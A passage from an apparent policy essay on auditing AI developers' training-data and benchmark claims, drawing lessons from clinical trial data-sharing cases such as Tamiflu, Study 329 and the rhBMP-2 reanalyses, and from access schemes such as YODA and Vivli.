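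Synthetic data can carry the same knowledge without any shared weights. Suppose an older model that has seen the test writes practice questions for a new model. Some may be reworded test questions, which can raise a score, as the retold murder mysteries did. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that comparing hashes would miss these. A search by meaning might find them, but not a method that the older model learned from the test and then used in solutions to other problems.

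In some forms of distillation, the new model also learns from the probabilities the older model assigns to each possible next word, which do not appear in the text. The training record therefore has to identify every model that wrote or graded training material, and the auditor has to examine what those models trained on.

A record of training also doesn't cover what the model looks up when it answers. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, proof of the training data would not show which pages the agents read. For a simple test, secure hardware could run the model without internet access and sign the full prompt, the answer and a hash of the weights. The full prompt matters because it could contain a hint.

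A zero-knowledge proof could do much of this without secure hardware. Xia and colleagues list a vendor's system that runs a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second with such proofs, so proving how a model produced an answer is already far more practical than proving how it was trained. If the model can use tools, the signed record must also include everything the tools returned. The developer has to set up the signing before the session starts, because a signature added later can't show that the log was complete.

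## What clinical trial data sharing shows

Cryptographic proofs of training are still experimental, but outsiders in medicine already check companies' claims against the companies' own data. Drug companies usually test their own products and report the results, which doctors rely on when deciding what to prescribe. For decades, outsiders could rarely compare these reports with the data behind them. They now have more access, and their experience shows what it can reveal, how long it takes and how companies resist it.

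### Four levels of record

In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo and compare the two groups. The trial produces four main kinds of records.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Journal article | A summary of a few pages |
| Clinical study report | The protocol (the plan fixed before the trial), the analysis plan and full tables of results, often thousands of pages |
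| Individual patient data | A dataset with each patient's treatment, measurements and side effects |
| Case report forms | What the doctors wrote down at each visit |

Journal articles leave out much of the information needed to judge a clinical trial. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a check for 12 such items, including how the researchers randomized patients and what side effects occurred. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items and journal articles on only 46%. The two figures cover partly different trials, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

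### Tamiflu

Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Roche's flu drug Tamiflu. American, European and Australian authorities said that the drug reduced complications. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most of these claims to one 2003 paper that combined ten trials run by Roche. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of the same trials, had concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications, and made Roche say so on the label.

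Doshi and his co-authors were updating a review of flu drugs for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. In December 2009, after they publicly questioned the evidence, Roche promised to release full study reports for the ten trials "within the coming days". Over the next year and a half, it sent them about 3,200 pages, only part of the reports.

According to Doshi and colleagues, Roche's reasons for withholding the data kept changing. It first said another team was already doing a similar analysis. It also offered a confidentiality contract that would have kept all the data secret and barred the reviewers from revealing that the contract existed. Later it cited patient privacy and intellectual property, questioned the reviewers' objectivity, and told them they already had everything they needed. The reviewers replied that a trial protocol contains no patient's details and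 that Roche could remove names from the rest. They accepted that Roche's request to see their analysis plan was reasonable.

In 2011 the reviewers got tens of thousands of pages from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) through a freedom of information request. Even the EMA did not have full reports for at least 15 of the trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. The pages it released showed serious side effects in trials whose published articles had reported none.

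Roche released the full reports in 2013, more than three years after promising to. The finished review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), drew on more than 160,000 pages about 46 trials of Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza. Jefferson and colleagues found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours and did not reduce hospital admissions.

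The reports did not end the argument over oseltamivir. According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, both sides agree that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day, but they disagree about how it works. Randomized trials cannot settle whether it prevents deaths, because none have studied severe outcomes. Observational studies of hospital patients suggest that it does, and the article recommends the drug for people in hospital with flu. Full access to the trials could correct claims about them but not answer questions they had not studied.

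### Study 329

In the 1990s the company that is now GSK tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on adolescents with depression. The trial, known as Study 329, assigned 275 patients to paroxetine, imipramine (an older drug), or a placebo for eight weeks. The 2001 journal article described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective" (Doshi, 2015).

In 2013, researchers asked drug companies to correct misreported trials and said that outsiders would do so if the companies did not. GSK stood by the published article on Study 329, so an outside team reanalysed the trial. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) followed the original protocol and found that neither of the two drugs tested worked better than the placebo. Scores on a depression scale from 0 to 52 fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The protocol had set 4 points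 as the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

The company had calculated its results correctly. The team's figures for the outcomes named in the protocol matched those in the company's study report, and none showed a significant benefit. The significant results in the 2001 article came from four outcomes that were not in the protocol. According to its study report, the company added these outcomes in an analysis plan before anyone knew which patients had received which drug, but the team repeatedly asked GSK for this plan and never got it. The team needed only the protocol and the study report to uncover the problem, and both were already on GSK's website.

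The side effects were harder to check. Trials record adverse events, meaning any harmful change in a patient, whether or not the drug caused it.

| | 2001 article | Company's study report | 2015 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events, paroxetine (93 patients) | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| Adverse events, placebo (87 patients) | 207 | 277 | 330 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour, paroxetine | 5 | 7 | 11 |
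| Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour, placebo | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Part of the difference came from how the company labelled and counted events. It mostly recorded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", a term that could also cover mood swings. The article left out events that affected fewer than 5% of patients, and agitation could fall below this threshold if some cases were recorded as "anxiety" and others as "nervousness". The article also grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every patient group and so hid the difference between the groups in psychiatric events.

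The team needed the case report forms, about 77,000 pages, to see what the doctors had originally written. GSK provided them through a remote desktop, where the researchers could view only one page at a time and could not print, add notes or sort the pages. In practice only one person could do the work, and reading 93 of the 275 forms took about 1,000 hours. At least 1,000 pages were missing. Of the 159 adverse events in the 31 paroxetine forms the team read, 23 were not in GSK's listings.

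The team had chosen mainly patients who had dropped out or become suicidal, so the share of missing events might differ in the other forms. Le Noury and colleagues also had competing interests. One was an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse documents for a lawsuit over Study 329. To limit bias, they coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and they published their data tables so that others could code the events differently. They acknowledge that a few of the suicidal events are open to interpretation. The finding that the drug did no better than the placebo depends much less on such judgements.

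The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data* reports GSK's reply that clear warnings had been on the label for more than a decade. GSK also said, correctly, that it had helped the team by providing the data.

The reanalysis did not get the original article withdrawn. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), the journal first attached a warning to the article in 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to have it retracted. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, and the journal's review was still under way in April. GSK paid $3 billion in 2012 to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents.

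### Two teams with the same data

The third case tested whether independent analysts given the same data would reach the same conclusions. Medtronic sold a protein called rhBMP-2, which surgeons use to fuse vertebrae by making bone grow between them. Doctors began to report side effects that were missing from the early studies. An inquiry by US Senate staff found that Medtronic had been heavily involved in writing its consultants' journal articles, according to *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2*.

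In August 2011, Medtronic agreed to hand over its data through the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project. YODA invited applications and chose teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University. In December, both teams received data on each of 2,091 patients from 17 trials, along with protocols and internal reports. Each team registered its plan publicly, had no contact with the other while working, and sent questions through a YODA coordinator instead of to Medtronic. A Medtronic representative and others commented on the drafts. Both teams published in June 2013, 18 months after they got the data.

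*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials of recombinant human bone* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) compares the two teams' results. Its co-authors include a member of each team. The figures below are ratios, so 1.14 means that the outcome was 14% more common with rhBMP-2 than with the alternative, usually a bone graft. If the 95% confidence interval in brackets includes 1, the difference could be due to chance.

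| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03–1.25), all surgery | 1.05 (0.88–1.24), surgery from the front; 1.16 (0.96–1.41), surgery from the back |
| Cancer at 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98–6.00) |
| Cancer at up to 48 months | 1.98 (0.86–4.54) | 1.82 (0.84–3.95) |

York reported that rhBMP-2 improved fusion, while Oregon found no clear improvement. Yet Oregon's estimate for surgery from the back was slightly higher than York's for all surgery, but it was not statistically significant because Oregon had split the trials by type of surgery, leaving fewer patients in each group. The teams disagreed about whether to combine the trials, which is a matter of judgement, not about what had happened to the patients.

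Their advice also differed somewhat. York concluded that the benefits for pain were too small to matter and that doctors should explain the possible risks to patients. Oregon found it hard to say when surgeons should use the product at all. Low and colleagues regard these differences as a reason to give more than one team access to the data. If only one team had analyzed the data, readers might have taken its interpretation for the only defensible one.

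### Who decides on a request

Drug regulators are in the strongest position to demand trial data, because a company cannot sell a new medicine without their approval. The FDA usually receives individual patient data and can rerun the company's calculations, while the EMA has relied mainly on study reports. For a long time, both agencies treated most of what they received as confidential, so doctors had to trust the regulator as well as the company.

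The EMA changed this with Policy 0070, adopted in 2014. After deciding on an application to sell a medicine across the European Union, the agency publishes the company's clinical reports. Anyone who registers can read them on screen, and non-commercial researchers can download them. Companies propose redactions and the EMA decides which to accept. In practice the policy covers reports but not individual patient data. Publication also depends on the agency's resources. The EMA suspended most of it in 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in 2023.

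Researchers who want individual patient data usually apply to a gatekeeper organisation rather than directly to the company. The best known are YODA, Vivli and ClinicalStudyDataRequest, a site that GSK set up in 2013 and opened to other companies.

| Route | Who decides | Where outsiders work | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA Policy 0070 | Nobody has to approve a reader | On their own computers | Redacted reports only |
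| YODA | YODA | Usually on a secure platform | Qualified researchers with a non-commercial scientific purpose |
| Vivli | An independent panel | Usually on Vivli's secure platform | Scientific merit and compliance with patients' consent |
| ClinicalStudyDataRequest | An independent panel | On a secure platform | A research plan and a data agreement |

Companies describe these arrangements in the articles that report their trials. *Disease progression patterns and association of prostate-specific antigen level with risk of* explains that Bayer takes no part in the panel's decisions. But Bayer sets the criteria for which studies appear on Vivli, and a panel can't grant access to a trial that the company has not listed. Johnson & Johnson's drug companies make data available through YODA only after the study has ended and regulators have finished any review, according to *Niraparib and abiraterone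 acetate plus prednisone for HRR-deficient metastatic castration-sensitive prostate cancer*.

The gatekeepers expect researchers to publish what they find, which is the opposite of the contract that Roche offered the Tamiflu reviewers. The main burden on researchers is delay. Approval for Roche's data on Vivli usually takes two to five months (*Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors*). For one trial that was still running, outsiders will have to wait at least 18 months after the last patient's visit before they can apply (*Autogene cevumeran with or without atezolizumab in advanced solid tumors*). They would therefore start work about two years after the trial ended. Vivli's platform is free for the first 365 days and then charges by the day (*Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*). A team that needed as long as York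 and Oregon did would pay for about six months.

### How often the data arrives and what reanalysis finds

For many trials, no intermediary controls access to the data, so outsiders have to ask the researchers themselves. Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, tested this by requesting data from 37 trials published in *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, sending up to three reminders. Both journals required authors to share their data as a condition of publication.

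Researchers shared usable data for 17 of the 37 trials, or 46%. Those who shared took a median of 4 days, though the slowest took 191. Nine teams never replied or stopped replying, and six refused. One group wanted £607 to prepare the data from its two trials. Nobody gave privacy as a reason. Most of the trials had no industry funding, so commercial secrecy can't explain much of the shortfall. Preparing data for strangers takes work, and the researchers may have had little reason to do it once their articles were published.

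Weaker rules seem to achieve even less. In 2016 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors proposed to make data sharing compulsory, but a year later it required only a statement of whether data would be shared. Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Sharing After Implementation...*, examined 487 trials in three leading journals. Of these, 334 had statements saying that data would be shared, but only two datasets were publicly available on a journal's website. Other data may have been shared through a gatekeeper or on request, so the true rate may be higher. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 surgical trials from before the rule with 65 from after it and found no association between the rule and data sharing. *Medical journal requirements for clinical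 trial data sharing* (Naudet) calls for a stricter policy that journals enforce.

The data that did arrive mostly supported the original articles. Naudet and colleagues fully reproduced the main results of 14 of the 17 trials. They found errors in two others that did not change the conclusions, and they could not repeat the analysis of the last one because the article didn't explain its methods well enough.

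By contrast, an earlier survey by Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues, published in 2014, found 37 published reanalyses of trials, of which 13 (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original about which patients to treat. Only five of the 37 came from entirely independent authors. The two results are compatible because Naudet's team repeated the original calculation, while many of the reanalyses in Ebrahim's survey used a different statistical method or defined the outcome differently. A reanalysis that overturns a result is also easier to publish than one that confirms it, so 35% probably overstates how often reanalysis changes the conclusion.

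Naudet's 82% success rate may be too reassuring, because researchers who expected trouble may have been less willing to share. Most of those who shared sent data that was already cleaned and ready to analyse. Reanalysing such data can reveal a mistake in the final calculation but not one made earlier, when someone turned the doctors' notes into the dataset. In Study 329, the company's calculations for the planned outcomes would have passed the test that Naudet's team used.

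### What carries over to training data

Study 329 shows that outsiders need different records for different questions. The protocol and the study report were enough to show that the drug did not beat the placebo, but suicidal behaviour was partly hidden under labels such as "emotional lability", and someone had to read the forms to find it. Training data is similar. An auditor can use a manifest to check whether a developer trained on user conversations, but needs the text itself to find reworded test questions. In Soofi S, the whole GPQA test was under the label "train".

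AI developers could also adopt medicine's practice of registering trials in advance. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to enter a trial's design and main outcomes in a public register before the first patient joins. Readers can then see whether the published outcomes match the planned ones and whether some trials were never published. An AI developer could register a planned test by naming the model version, the benchmark, the number of attempts and the decontamination method, and could publish a commitment to the training data at the same time. Registration would make it harder to run 20 versions of a model and report only the best. The FrontierMath Erdős test came close to this practice by fixing its problems and budget beforehand.

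Registration would help less with unexpected capabilities, such as PaLM's ability in Bengali. The developer could still register a follow-up test before running it, as drug researchers do when they use a new trial to confirm an unexpected result.

Auditors should register their plans too. York and Oregon did so before they published anything, and GSK saw and approved the Study 329 team's plan. If an auditor decides what counts as a semantic duplicate only after seeing the matches, the developer can fairly suspect the auditor of choosing the definition to produce a scandal. Even with fixed plans, two auditors may disagree, for example about whether a shared algorithm makes two problems duplicates. As with rhBMP-2, the best response is to have two teams examine the data and publish both results.

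An independent panel could also decide who may examine training data. When Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with outside evaluators in 2026, the companies chose whom to admit. On Vivli, companies such as Bayer agree to the rules once and then leave individual decisions to the panel. Under the same rules, a developer could not reject an auditor for criticising it, as Roche tried to do with the Tamiflu reviewers. The panel would also need authority over the list of datasets, or developers could avoid scrutiny by leaving some out.

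Auditors could work on a secure platform, as medical researchers do, but the platform's design affects what they can find. GSK made every case report form available, but reading a third of them on its system took 1,000 hours. An auditor of training data should therefore test the system before signing the agreement, and insist on being able to run its own programs, open several documents side by side and save notes on the platform.

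### Where the comparison fails

Trial results are easier to check than claims about what a training corpus contains, because a trial is small and has a clear question. Study 329 had 275 patients, two main outcomes and a protocol for analysing them, so anyone with the full dataset could calculate the answer. A training corpus contains billions of documents that the developer collected for another purpose, and no protocol defines what would count as the model having been trained on a proof. The auditor has to choose a definition and then search for something that may not be there. Even with the same data, two teams may never agree that a search was thorough enough to show that an idea was absent.

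Patients in trials also sign consent forms, and Vivli's panel checks whether data requests comply with them. The medical editors argued in 2016 that researchers had an ethical duty to share trial data because participants had put themselves at risk. Neither point applies to most training data, because the people whose writing is in a web crawl didn't agree to take part or take a risk so that others could learn. Users who agree to let a developer train on their conversations are a partial exception.

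Training data also differs from trial data in its commercial value. By the time Johnson & Johnson shares a trial through YODA, regulators have usually reviewed the drug. Patents protect the drug, and many countries bar rivals for some years from using the company's trial data to get their own versions approved. An AI developer reuses much of its corpus to train its next model and protects that corpus mainly by keeping it secret. The developer may also have copied its text without permission, whereas a drug company made or paid for the records it shares.

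Delaying an audit would reduce the harm to the developer but also make the audit less useful. Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, so a correction after several years can still protect patients. Developers replace their models within months, so after a wait as long as the one for Roche's cancer trial, few people would still be using a model when outsiders started to examine its training data. A late audit would be more useful if the claim concerned a mathematical discovery, because people will still want to know who had the idea.

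In one way, AI claims are easier to check than clinical trial results. Repeating Study 329 would take years and expose another group of teenagers to a drug that probably doesn't help them, so the old data is almost irreplaceable. To check a benchmark score, an evaluator can write new questions in a few weeks and test the model on them without harming anyone.

The biggest difference from drug trials is that an AI developer doesn't need approval to claim that a capability is new. A drug company gives the FDA its data because it cannot sell the drug otherwise. An AI developer that announces a new theorem gets publicity immediately, and no authority can make it share data to keep that publicity. Journals, prize committees and leaderboard operators offer recognition that developers want, so they could ask for access to the data before accepting a result. Experience in medicine suggests that they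 should not accept a promise to share it later, since fewer than half of the trials that Naudet's team examined produced usable data after publication.
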